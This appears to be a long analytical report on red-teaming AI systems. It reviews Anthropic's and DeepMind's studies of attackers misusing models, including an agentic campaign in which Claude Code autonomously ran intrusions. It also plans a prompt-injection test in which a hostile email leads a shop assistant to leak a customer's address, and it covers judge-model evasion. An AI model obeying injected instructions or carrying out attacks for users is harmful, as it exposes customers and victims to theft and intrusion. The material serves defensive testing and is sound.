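Krawczyk and colleagues report ratings of prompt-injection datasets by the security company HiddenLayer. HiddenLayer recommended a Qualifire dataset of 5,000 prompts. About 60% of the prompts are harmless, so testers can also measure how often a filter wrongly blocks harmless ones. HiddenLayer advised against the much larger HackAPrompt dataset, which has 602,000 prompts, because it has no labels and covers a narrow range of attacks.

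Entries in the AI Incident Database take the most work, because each description is written for a general reader and is usually about 500 characters long. For the Morse code incident, an analyst would have to read the attached reports to learn what the message said, which system decoded it and why the bot had permission to move money. The shop's team could then send its assistant a refund request in Morse code. If the email filter lets the request through and the assistant decodes and obeys it, the team has found that the model can read messages the filter can't.

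## Developers' records of how attackers use AI

Public incident databases depend on somebody noticing an attack and writing about it. Companies that run AI models can instead look in their own logs for requests from attackers seeking a model's help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind have each published a study that starts from this kind of misuse.

Both studies concern attacks carried out with AI, usually against ordinary computers or people. A red team can learn from them which parts of an attack people delegate to a model, and so how to imitate an attacker who uses one, but not how to fool an assistant like the shop's.

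### How Anthropic chose 832 accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a post on the site of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards had flagged some of the accounts, and the company's investigators had found others. The study excluded other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. For each account, the analysts summarised what the user had done, identified the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics.

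An "observation" seems to mean one technique used by one account, however many times the account used it, since the mean of 16.7 observations per account is close to the median of 16 different techniques per account. If so, someone who asked for help with malware every day for a month counts once under malware.

Verizon published figures from 11 months of the same data in its 2026 report on data breaches, so those figures are not an independent source.

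### What attackers asked Claude to do

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening the victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network (lateral movement) | 6.5% |

The malware row covers 560 accounts and the lateral movement row 54. Guru and colleagues use "malware" broadly, to include code that hides inside another program, scripts for managing large numbers of accounts, and scripts for getting around the checks by which websites recognise a browser. The percentages also depend on whether accounts or observations are counted, since lateral movement involves 6.5% of accounts but makes up only 0.7% of observations.

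It is less clear how far attackers have moved beyond preparation. Anthropic's short summary of the study concludes that attackers are using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. The full post gives a more cautious account, which fits the data better. Guru and colleagues report that attackers used models mostly in the early stages throughout the year, with a "subtle directional shift" within that pattern. Between the two halves of the year, account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a compromised system) rose by 8.9% and phishing fell by 8.6%, but the post doesn't specify whether these are relative changes or percentage points.

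### Why the number of techniques no longer separates the skilled from the unskilled

Threat analysts have long treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of a capable attacker, because each technique used to take time to learn. Now a beginner can ask an AI model for a malicious program, a way to disguise it and a script that collects passwords, all in one afternoon. An analyst who counts techniques will count the same three for this beginner as for an expert.

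In Anthropic's data, the least and most skilled users used similar numbers of techniques on average, about 16 and 20 respectively, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), a reprint of the company's summary. The number of techniques is also a weak predictor of how dangerous an account is. Its correlation with Anthropic's risk score is 0.27, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in the score (0.27 squared). About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and their risk was statistically indistinguishable from that of accounts that used only the chat window.

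The words "no longer" should be read with caution for two reasons. Guru and colleagues write that 16 techniques "may have signaled" a well-resourced operation five years ago, but they have no comparable figures from that time. They also excluded accounts with too little detail to map, which probably include many that tried only one or two techniques. If most of those users were beginners, excluding them would have narrowed the measured gap between skilled and unskilled users.

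The most dangerous account in the study used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts that Anthropic rates as low-risk. Anthropic calls the attacker GTG-1002 and described the campaign publicly in November 2025. The attacker ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and connected it to open-source hacking tools. The model then ran commands, read the results and chose what to do next. The campaign compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries.

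### The rise from 33% to 56%

Anthropic scores each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply instead, so a zero in any part makes the score zero. Suppose a user with clear malicious intent gets working malware from the model but has no known victim, and the three parts come to 20, 30 and 0. Multiplying gives 0, while adding gives 50, so the account isn't overlooked. Guru and colleagues accept that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

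The share of the accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more users asking for help inside networks they had already entered.

They also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but the percentages can't show this by themselves, and the post doesn't give the number of accounts in each half. If 521 of the 832 came from the first half and 311 from the second, there would have been about 175 accounts of medium risk or higher in both, and the whole rise in their share would come from a fall in low-risk accounts. That could happen if investigators stopped writing up minor cases. The score also includes the model's contribution, so a more capable Claude could have raised it without any change in what attackers wanted.

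The same problem affects the finding that lateral movement is the strongest marker of a dangerous account. The 54 accounts that used it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. But lateral movement is among the activities weighted most heavily in the scoring, so the weighting itself accounts for part of that gap. Guru and colleagues did check one component for circularity. When they removed technical skill from the score, the ranking of accounts hardly changed.

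### Where Anthropic says ATT&CK falls short

All 13,873 observations fitted somewhere in ATT&CK. Guru and colleagues object that ATT&CK has no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack, decides where to go next and carries on without a human, which is what made GTG-1002 unusual. They want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing techniques, and say they are discussing this with MITRE.

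MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, which records the same attack for version 19 of ATT&CK, shows the difficulty. It lists the search for privileged accounts in a victim's database under the ordinary technique Account Discovery, with a comment that the attacker used Claude Code to do it. A program that counts techniques would therefore miss the use of AI, even though a human reader would see it.

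MITRE's approach is defensible because a defender who watches the database sees the same queries whoever wrote them. But a red team emulating GTG-1002 should also record how fast the attack ran and who made the decisions, because ATT&CK's list of techniques leaves out both. If testers worked through the attacker's 30 techniques by hand over a fortnight, the company's analysts might catch them on the third day. An agent that went through the same list in an afternoon could finish before anyone read the first alert.

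### What ATT&CK added in 2026

MITRE published version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026, four months after Anthropic's post. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study site for security exams, lists two prompt-injection techniques among the new entries. SCYTHE, which sells software for imitating attackers, names two more AI-related techniques that MITRE had added in version 19 in April.

| Technique | Version | Tactic | Role of the AI |
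|---|---|---|---|
| Query Public AI Services | 19 | Reconnaissance | Tool |
| Generate Content | 19 | Resource Development | Tool |
| Direct Prompt Injection | 20 | Execution | Target |
| Indirect Prompt Injection | 20 | Execution | Target |

ATT&CK now overlaps with ATLAS, which already included prompt injection. ATT&CK's new entries make sense in a catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers, since many employees now run agents that can execute commands, and an attacker who controls the agent controls the machine. SCYTHE argues that MITRE adds techniques to ATT&CK only after seeing them in real operations. If so, an ATT&CK entry is stronger evidence of real-world use than an ATLAS entry, because ATLAS accepts laboratory results. However, a single operation may be enough for a technique to enter ATT&CK.

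None of the four techniques describes an agent running a whole attack, and MITRE hasn't created a tactic for that. It has added only one tactic since version 18, by splitting Defense Evasion in April. Defense Evasion was the largest category in Anthropic's study, with 84.4% of the accounts.

### From 12,000 misuse attempts to seven attack chains

Google DeepMind used records of misuse to design tests of a model. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing tests because a model's success on, say, a reverse-engineering puzzle doesn't show a defender what to fix. It proposes measuring how much cheaper AI makes attacks, by choosing a basket of typical attacks and following their cost as models improve. The paper compares this to the way economists measure inflation by following the price of a basket of typical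 goods.

Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to fill the basket. Most or all of them seem to be requests to Gemini, Google's model, from known government-backed hacking groups in over 20 countries. The published examples include looking up an organisation's staff, adding encryption to malware and making fraudulent business emails more persuasive. One attack could produce hundreds of such requests, so what the abstract calls instances of "AI involvement in cyber incidents" may represent far fewer than 12,000 attacks.

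The team also used breach investigations by Mandiant, which Google owns, and a public list of major cyber events. It chose attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, and arrived at seven types:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service
- interception of traffic between two parties (man in the middle)
- SQL injection
- attacks through flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about (zero-days)
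- cross-site scripting, which plants a malicious script in a web page

The misuse records probably had less influence on this list than a reader would infer from the headline number. None of the printed examples mentions denial of service, SQL injection, interception or cross-site scripting, and an experienced analyst could have written the same list without any AI data. The analysis of costly steps and the chart of possible savings also leave out cross-site scripting and cover only the other six types.

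### Finding the costly steps

Rodriguez and colleagues then divide each attack into the seven phases of the Cyberattack Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. To find out which phases cost the most, they took 13 famous attacks from 2010 onwards, such as Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. Ten security experts at Google each assessed two of them, so seven attacks had two estimates and six had one. For every phase, the experts estimated the working days and other expenses that a colleague of average skill would need to repeat the attack without AI. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000. They call a phase a bottleneck if it accounts for at least 10% of the total cost.

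| Phase | A recorded use of AI | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Looking up an organisation's staff | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization (preparing the malware or lure) | Adding encryption to malware | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Making fraudulent emails more persuasive | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to get in) | Attacking a router | 4 | 9.8% |
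| Installation (securing a lasting foothold) | Deploying an Outlook plug-in silently | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Reading a Windows event log remotely | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives (theft or damage) | Automating data theft from Gmail accounts | 5 | 17.6% |

The paper wrongly presents the averages as covering only the attacks in which a phase was a bottleneck. If they did, none could be below 10%, but four are. They also add up to about 100%, so they must be averages over all 13 attacks. This makes weaponization look more important, because it must have taken about half of the cost in the nine attacks where it was a bottleneck.

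If a phase makes up a share w of the cost and AI cuts the cost of that phase by a fraction r, the saving on the whole attack is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₇r₇.

Halving the cost of weaponization would save an attacker about 18% of the attack's total cost, while making installation free would save about 3%. This is a good argument for testing models on the expensive phases first. The argument is weaker for an attacker who can't do one of the phases at all, because a model that supplies the missing skill makes the attack possible, even if that phase costs little.

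The dollar amounts are sensitive to outliers. The last phase cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign. The 13 attacks were selected because they did, or could have done, exceptional damage, so the shares may not apply to an ordinary fraud. The estimates also do not use the misuse records.

### Fifty challenges for Gemini

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that evaluates AI models. The challenges were unpublished, which reduced the risk that the model had seen the answers in training. In each one, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by breaking into a system or getting past its defences. It had 30 turns per challenge, with one command in each turn, and solved 11 of the 50.

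| Skill | Success rate | Solved, if each challenge counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Developing malware | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Gathering information | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The paper gives only percentages. The counts in the last column are the only whole numbers that match those percentages and add up to 11 out of 50. Only one information-gathering challenge was solved, and a second success would have doubled the rate, so this is weak evidence for the paper's claim that AI shows "significant potential" in reconnaissance. The result for avoiding detection is stronger, and it supports the paper's criticism that evaluators had concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected evasion.

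Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mostly helped them work faster and on a larger scale. The model often failed because it made simple syntax errors or tried small variations of the same idea.

This is still the clearest published method for turning intelligence about attackers into an evaluation of a model, though it has two gaps. Phishing is first on the list of attack types, but none of the four skills involves persuading a person. The plan also called for a "cost differential score" showing how much the model changes the cost of an attack. The paper reports success rates and includes a shaded chart of possible savings, but it gives no such score, and an 11% success rate doesn't show how many working days an attacker would save.

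The authors suggest that red teams combine what is known about a particular group with the phases in which attackers use AI and the evidence on cost. Their example is APT42, an Iranian state group that uses false identities and patient correspondence to get into the accounts of journalists, academics and activists. Testers emulating the group could let a model research the staff and draft the messages, then carry out the later steps themselves. After the GTG-1002 campaign, they might reasonably let an agent attempt those steps too.

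### Evaluations since 2025

The score of 11 out of 50 no longer reflects what AI can do. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests models in simulated company networks, reports that leading systems can exploit real web vulnerabilities, advance through internal networks and alter malicious code to get past a machine's defences. Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which was Gemini 2.0 Flash's weakest skill.

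DeepMind's argument for testing every phase is less dated than its score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise calls for evaluations that cover every phase from reconnaissance to action and examine how a model adapts to defences. No one seems to have published a repeat of the costing, or of the 50 challenges with a newer model. Outsiders would struggle to do either because the challenges and the misuse records are private.

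### Who is missing from the records

An attacker appears in Anthropic's study only after using Claude, getting caught and leaving enough detail behind. Each condition can change the percentages.

Detection has the most obvious effect on these records. Suppose 1,000 accounts use a model to write malware and another 1,000 use it only for phishing. If the company catches 40% of the malware writers and 20% of the phishers, it bans 400 and 200 accounts, so malware writers make up two-thirds of the banned accounts but only half of the abusers. Malware may well be easier to spot, because a phishing email can look like ordinary business correspondence. An attacker who poses convincingly as a security tester is harder to catch whatever the task.

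The requirement for detail probably favours long sessions and users of Claude Code, whose logs contain commands and their results. This would raise both the median of 16 techniques and the 80% share for Claude Code. Some attackers may also be counted more than once because they hold several accounts or opened another after a ban.

A developer's records don't include attackers who use another company's model or run one on their own hardware. DeepMind's records are also likely to miss beginners who work alone, because Google looked at groups it already knew. Such beginners may be common in Anthropic's data.

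A campaign that MITRE added to ATT&CK in version 20 shows how much a single AI provider can miss. Dragos, an industrial-security company, covers what is almost certainly the same campaign in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. The report describes an attacker who used commercial AI to break into 11 Mexican government organisations and a water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. The AI identified a neighbouring network that ran industrial equipment, without any prompting about such equipment. According to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*, the attacker used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and presented the requests as part of a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to report flaws. Researchers at another firm, Gambit, uncovered the attack because the attacker's conversations with Claude were accessible online. The attack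 fell within Anthropic's study period, but Anthropic could at best have seen the part that went through Claude.

### What the percentages apply to

The 67.3% figure applies to the accounts that Anthropic caught, banned and could describe in detail. Anthropic can use it to decide which kinds of misuse its safeguards should look for, provided it remembers that the sample depends partly on what those safeguards already detect. The figure is only a rough guide to all abusers of Claude, and it measures neither the share of AI-using attackers who write malware nor the share of malware that people write with AI.

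The 6.5% for lateral movement may be lower than the true share, because attackers capable of moving through a network may prefer a model that no company can monitor. The count is more reliable than the percentage. If the analysts labelled the accounts correctly, at least 54 accounts asked Claude for help with lateral movement, so a red team can include it in an exercise as an observed threat.

Neither study measures how often AI-assisted attacks succeed or how common they are. Many of the records are requests for help, which don't show that an attack took place or worked. To measure how common these attacks are, investigators would have to establish whether the attacker used a model in each break-in. They often can't tell from the traces on the victim's network, because a command looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

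## From catalogue to test, planning a red-team exercise on an AI assistant

After finding a threat in a catalogue, a red team still has to turn it into an input it can send to a running system. The example is again the shop's customer-service assistant, which in this exercise reads customers' emails and the shop's own documents, looks up orders, and drafts replies that an employee checks before sending. The team leaves refunds for a later exercise. All details about the shop are invented.

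### Starting from the harm

The team first draws how data moves through the system and notes who can influence each flow.

| Flow | Who can influence it | What the shop could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email to assistant | Anyone with an email address | Control over what the assistant does |
| Company documents to assistant | Staff and a freelance editor | Correct answers |
| Order database to assistant | The assistant, which chooses what to look up | Customers' addresses and order histories |
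| Draft to employee to customer | The assistant, then the employee | The last check before data leaves the shop |

The drawing shows a problem before anyone has written a hostile email. The order database answers every query from the assistant, including those prompted by a stranger's email.

The team could now go through ATLAS from the first tactic to the last, or it could choose a harmful outcome first and then work back to the ways an attacker could cause it. Microsoft's AI red team takes the second approach. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 of that team's operations up to October 2024, advises testers to do the same and reports that it makes useful findings more likely. The outcome depends on where a model is used as well as on what it can do, since the same model is more dangerous when summarising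 patient records than when helping with short stories.

The shop's team picks one outcome, that a stranger learns where a customer lives, and lists who might cause it. An outsider can send emails, a real customer can do the same with a genuine order number, and the freelance editor can change the documents. Bullwinkel and colleagues would add an ordinary customer who means no harm, such as one who is sent the address of someone with the same name. They think a harmful result is probably worse when a user reaches it by accident than when an attacker causes it. The team writes a separate test for the shared name and bases this exercise on the outsider, who needs the least access.

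### Filtering ATLAS

ATLAS listed 170 techniques and sub-techniques in August 2026. The team rules out most of them by asking whether an outsider with an email account could use the technique and whether it could expose a customer's address.

| Technique | Why it does or doesn't fit | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The outsider's email goes straight into the model's input | Test |
| Collecting data through an agent's tools | The order lookup can return any customer's record | Test |
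| Sending data out through an agent's tools | Replies go to outsiders, but an employee reads them first | Test, with the employee included |
| Poisoning an agent's memory | The assistant keeps nothing between emails | Drop until the shop adds a memory |
| Changing an agent's configuration | The outsider has no staff login | Leave for another exercise |
| Training a substitute model | A copy of the model wouldn't contain the order database | Drop |

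The team writes down the reason for each decision, because a new feature can reverse it.

The maturity labels come second and mainly help the team estimate how much work each test will take. In its OpenClaw review, MITRE gave the label "realized" to the technique of sending data out through an agent's tools, so the team can expect to find a real case to read about.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also suggest choosing techniques according to the model's capability. A large model may understand instructions in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, but a small model may not, so testing the small one with encoded attacks would probably waste time. They found that larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series generally followed instructions better, which may make them easier to jailbreak. A shop that upgrades its model should therefore revisit the techniques it dropped because the old model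 wasn't capable enough.

### Choosing a pattern and writing the scenario

The team looks for a case study with the same structure as its own problem. The one-click attack on OpenClaw is a poor match because it exploits ordinary software around the model. A closer match is another OpenClaw case, in which HiddenLayer planted instructions in a web page and the agent read them as part of its normal work. The shop's team can keep that sequence but replace the page with an email and the remote commands with the order lookup.

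Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack that is closer still. A scammer emails a hidden instruction to somebody whose assistant summarises emails, and the assistant puts a malicious link in its summary. They break attacks like this into five parts (system, actor, tactics and techniques, weakness, impact) and use the names from ATT&CK and ATLAS where they can. The table applies their scheme to the shop, with the procedure on its own line and a success criterion added.

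| Part | The shop's scenario |
|---|---|
| System | A test copy of the assistant, with the real documents and made-up customers |
| Actor | An outsider who knows a customer's name and wants her home address |
| Techniques | Prompt injection, then collecting data through the agent's tools |
| Procedure | Send what looks like an ordinary question, with an instruction to look up the other customer and include her details |
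| Weakness | The model can't reliably separate instructions from data, and the lookup accepts any name |
| Impact | A stranger can find a customer's home |
| Success | The made-up customer's street or postcode appears in the draft reply |

This isn't strictly adversary emulation, because HiddenLayer's researchers weren't real attackers and the shop has altered their method. The team should say so in its report.

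The success criterion needs the most care. Testers would often disagree about whether a result met a vague criterion such as "the assistant behaves unsafely". The team instead searches the assistant's draft for a made-up address that appears nowhere else in the system. Because the address is made up, no real customer is at risk if the attack works. The team also logs the cases in which the assistant looks up the wrong customer but leaves the address out of its draft. These don't count as successes, but they show that the injection worked and something later stopped the attack.

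### Running the attempts

The testers write five versions of the email and send each one ten times, making 50 attempts, each in a fresh conversation. They begin with simple wordings because Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic methods often work as well as attacks that use a model's gradients, and sometimes better. In one of that team's tests, a model that reads images usually refused a harmful request typed as text but often complied when the same request appeared on a picture.

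Tools can do much of the repetitive work. Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, an open-source program that generates variations of a prompt, sends them and scores the answers. MITRE's Secure AI project has prepared something closer to a complete exercise. According to Cunningham and Dotter, its first emulation scenarios cover prompt injection against organisational chatbots, and the supporting code consists of playbooks for Ansible, a program that sets up computers from written instructions. Testers can choose which model to put in the playbook, which should help a team repeat an exercise on a new model without rebuilding everything by hand.

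In May 2026 MITRE was planning to publish the code through the ATLAS pages on GitHub and to add plugins for Caldera, its platform for automating adversary emulation. A general playbook can set up a chatbot and attack it, but the shop's team would still have to write the part that exploits the shop's own order lookup, which accepts any name.

Many automated red-teaming systems use three models: an attacker that writes the attacks, the target that responds, and a judge that decides whether each attack worked. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) reports that older models often make better attackers, because newer ones refuse to write harmful prompts, while newer models make better judges. But in one experiment the review describes, small changes in the style of the answers increased a judge's miss rate on harmful answers by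 up to 24 percentage points. In extreme cases, a deliberate attack on the judge made it pass every harmful answer as safe.

The shop avoids most of this trouble because it searches for one address. A person can also read all 47 drafts in which the search doesn't find that address, in case the assistant described the customer's house without giving the street.

After sending the fixed emails, the testers should adapt by reading the assistant's reply, changing their approach and writing again, as a determined outsider would. Srivastava and colleagues describe defences that stopped nearly every attack in fixed tests but then failed against more than 90% of attacks designed around them. The testers should count the adapted attempts separately, since each depends on what they learned from the one before.

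### What three successes in 50 show

Suppose the made-up address appears in three of the 50 drafts. The usual measure is the attack success rate,

successes ÷ attempts = 3 ÷ 50 = 6%.

Another 50 attempts could easily produce one success or seven. A confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate. For small counts, a good choice is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

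where p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.06 and n = 50, it runs from about 2% to 16%. The simpler formula in most introductory textbooks would give −0.6% to 12.6%, and no attack can succeed less than 0% of the time.

The interval assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that none affects another. That may not hold for five wordings sent ten times each. If all three successes came from one wording, it worked three times in ten, and the other four failed in all 40 attempts. An outsider who found that wording would keep using it, so the rate that matters might be nearer 30% than 6%. The 30% figure rests on only ten attempts, so its interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The team should report results for each wording as well as the total.

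Srivastava and colleagues warn that a success rate applies only to one session and may not be reproducible, and they even call repeatability contrary to how generative models work. That seems too strong. Single answers vary, but the rate over many attempts can be stable if the model, its settings and the emails stay the same. They also recommend averaging over repeated runs.

A stable rate still doesn't show how much harm to expect. The expected number of successes in a month is

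success rate × number of attempts in the month,

and the test measures only the first of these.

| Hostile emails a month | If the rate is 2% | If it is 6% | If it is 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 600 | 1,600 |

The shop should expect a bad draft about every seven weeks if it receives ten hostile emails a month, and about 20 a day if it receives 10,000 a month. It can't tell from the test which row applies, because the testers decided how many emails to send.

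The shop can't work out how many bad drafts to expect just by testing more. With 300 successes in 5,000 attempts, the interval would shrink to between 5.4% and 6.7%, but the expected number of bad drafts would still range from fewer than one a month to several hundred. To choose a row in the table, the shop would have to search its real inbox for hostile instructions. The table also includes drafts that an employee would catch, and the 50 attempts don't measure how many.

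### Reporting, fixing and testing again

The report should let someone else repeat the test and understand its limits. For this exercise, it would give the model version, the documents loaded, what the testers knew, the five wordings, the results for each and the rule for success. Bullwinkel and colleagues are less exact in their published examples. They write that the image model "often complied". For a test of gender bias in generated pictures, they mention 50 images per prompt but print only four and give no totals. That is enough to explain a method, but not for the shop to tell whether next month's model is better.

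Microsoft's red team finds problems and leaves the fixes to the teams that build the products. The shop's developers could add a filter that looks for hostile instructions in emails, or they could change the lookup so that it returns only orders placed from the sender's own email address. The second is better because the wording of an email hardly matters if the lookup never returns another customer's address. This follows the advice of Bullwinkel and colleagues to assume that a model that receives untrusted input can produce any output and will reveal any private information in that input.

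The two fixes also need different tests. The team has to test the filter with many emails, and the results are hard to interpret if attacks rarely succeeded before the fix. If the true success rate was 2% and the filter does nothing, a second round of 50 attempts would still produce no successes about 36% of the time (0.98^50). A developer can test the restricted lookup by calling the database directly with a stranger's address and checking that it returns nothing. The team would still repeat the emails, in case the assistant can reach the same data by another route.

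The team then updates the threat model. It keeps the line about injected instructions, because the assistant may still follow them, but notes that they no longer give access to other customers' orders. It moves forged sender addresses up the list, because the lookup now relies on the address on the email. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that mitigations can create new risks in this way, and recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair. The Phi-3 models went through several such rounds.

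### How European banks organise the same work

The shop's team chose its own scenario, which is cheap but lets testers pick attacks they already know how to perform. TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming), a European Union framework, separates choosing the scenario from carrying out the attack. It tests banks and other financial firms by imitating real attackers on their live systems. EU law requires such tests at least every three years, and Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) adopted TIBER-EU for the large banks it supervises that must take these tests.

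The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) requires a bank to hire an outside intelligence provider. It also strongly encourages the use of outside testers, and requires it for the largest banks. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test. The people who defend the bank's systems don't, so the test also measures whether they notice the attack.

The provider studies the bank from the outside, looking for leaked passwords, careless posts by employees and exposed software. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) tells it to rank possible attackers by their intent and capability, explain why it excluded others, and match each attacker's methods to ATT&CK. The provider then proposes a longlist of scenarios, normally at least six. The head of the control team picks three or more, which together must threaten the availability, integrity and confidentiality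 of the bank's services or data. One of them may be a "scenario X", which can use methods that nobody has seen in an attack.

The testers turn the chosen scenarios into a detailed plan and have at least 12 weeks to carry it out. The ECB writes that the scenarios are "not a prescriptive playbook" and expects testers to find another way when they are blocked, but the control team and the authority's test manager must approve changes to the plan. If the testers get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as a login, and record that it did so. After the test, which nobody passes or fails, attackers and defenders write separate reports and go through the attack together step by step.

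AI red-teaming has adopted some of these practices. Microsoft describes each test in terms of an actor and uses ATT&CK's vocabulary, and MITRE's playbooks apply adversary emulation to chatbots. But Srivastava and colleagues cite a report from the Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre, that compares AI red-teaming with cyber red-teaming and finds the AI work fragmented. According to the report, most of that work consists of jailbreaks and similar prompts, with little threat modelling and inconsistent measures of success. It recommends borrowing the fixed stages and structured reporting of cyber exercises.

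AI teams have mostly not adopted TIBER-EU's separate intelligence provider or its secrecy. A small shop can't pay for a TIBER-EU test, but it could copy both ideas cheaply. Somebody outside the testing team could write the scenario and name a source for each step. With the manager's permission, the testers could also put 20 drafts containing the made-up address in an employee's ordinary queue and count how many go out. An employee who knew about the test would read more carefully than usual, so fewer drafts would go out than in normal work.

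A provider writing scenarios for an AI assistant would have less threat intelligence to draw on than a provider writing them for a bank's network. ATT&CK links its techniques to many named groups, but few public reports describe who attacks AI shop assistants. The 2025 guidance refers providers to ATT&CK and doesn't mention ATLAS, though this omission matters less now that ATT&CK includes prompt injection.

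TIBER-EU doesn't measure how common attacks are either. The ECB's (2025) guide for supervised banks describes the attackers to imitate as those "perceived as posing a genuine threat". That means judging who might attack and how skilfully, which a bank can do sensibly without knowing how often anyone tries.

### Why a full matrix doesn't show that a system is safe

Managers often want to know how much of the matrix a team has covered. Suppose the shop's testers find 40 techniques that apply to the assistant, try each one five times and see no successes. They could colour every relevant cell green, but an attack that works 6% of the time will fail five times in a row about 73% of the time (0.94 to the fifth power). If all 40 techniques worked at that rate, the team would expect about 29 of them to fail on all five tries.

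Testers could instead use the same 200 attempts on four techniques, 50 times each, which would give a much better estimate for those four and none for the other 36. A sensible compromise is to try every technique a few times, then use most of the remaining attempts on those that came close to working or would do the most damage.

Even unlimited attempts on every cell would leave gaps, because attackers combine techniques. With 170 entries, there are 28,730 ordered pairs and over 4.8 million ordered sequences of three. Most make no sense, but some are serious. In one operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues used prompts in a less common language to find the names of a system's internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the system write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. A team that tested each step separately could have judged the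 first one harmless.

Each cell in the matrix also stands for many procedures, and some dangers, such as unpublished attacks and honest mistakes, have no cell. Developers can also tune a system to the tests. Srivastava and colleagues describe systems that do well on familiar attacks and much worse on unfamiliar ones, so a vendor who trains a filter on the examples in a public catalogue may pass the tests across the matrix without adding much protection.

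Coverage is still worth recording because it shows what nobody has tried, but presenting it as proof is a problem. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that treating red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater". A fully green matrix with no attempt counts would fit that description well.

### NIST's proof about fixed safeguards

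On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. If the proof is correct, no finite test could show that an assistant's guardrails will always hold. Vassilev, the lead author on NIST's taxonomy, first presented the proof in the preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) and published it in the magazine IEEE Security & Privacy in May (Vassilev, 2026).

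Vassilev treats safeguards as a checker, C, which receives a statement T and a proposed proof p and returns 1 if p proves T. The main theorem is that every checker misses some true statement, whatever proof it receives:

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in a form that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
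2. Take a number n and the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Now write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, and then outputs that prompt. The program has a fixed length apart from the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write (20 bits if n is a million). For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits.
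4. If the search ever succeeded, a short program would have output a prompt that only long programs can output. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker can't verify any of those true statements.

This establishes a limit on what a checker can prove about prompts, but Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from it. The unprovable statements are about how long a program must be to output a prompt, which has no bearing on whether the prompt is harmful or gets through. The prompts in the proof are also, by definition, ones that the policy blocks. A single rule that rejects every prompt is a counterexample, because it is finite and nobody can evade it, though it would make the assistant useless. To support NIST's claim, a theorem would have to apply to safeguards that still let ordinary requests through.

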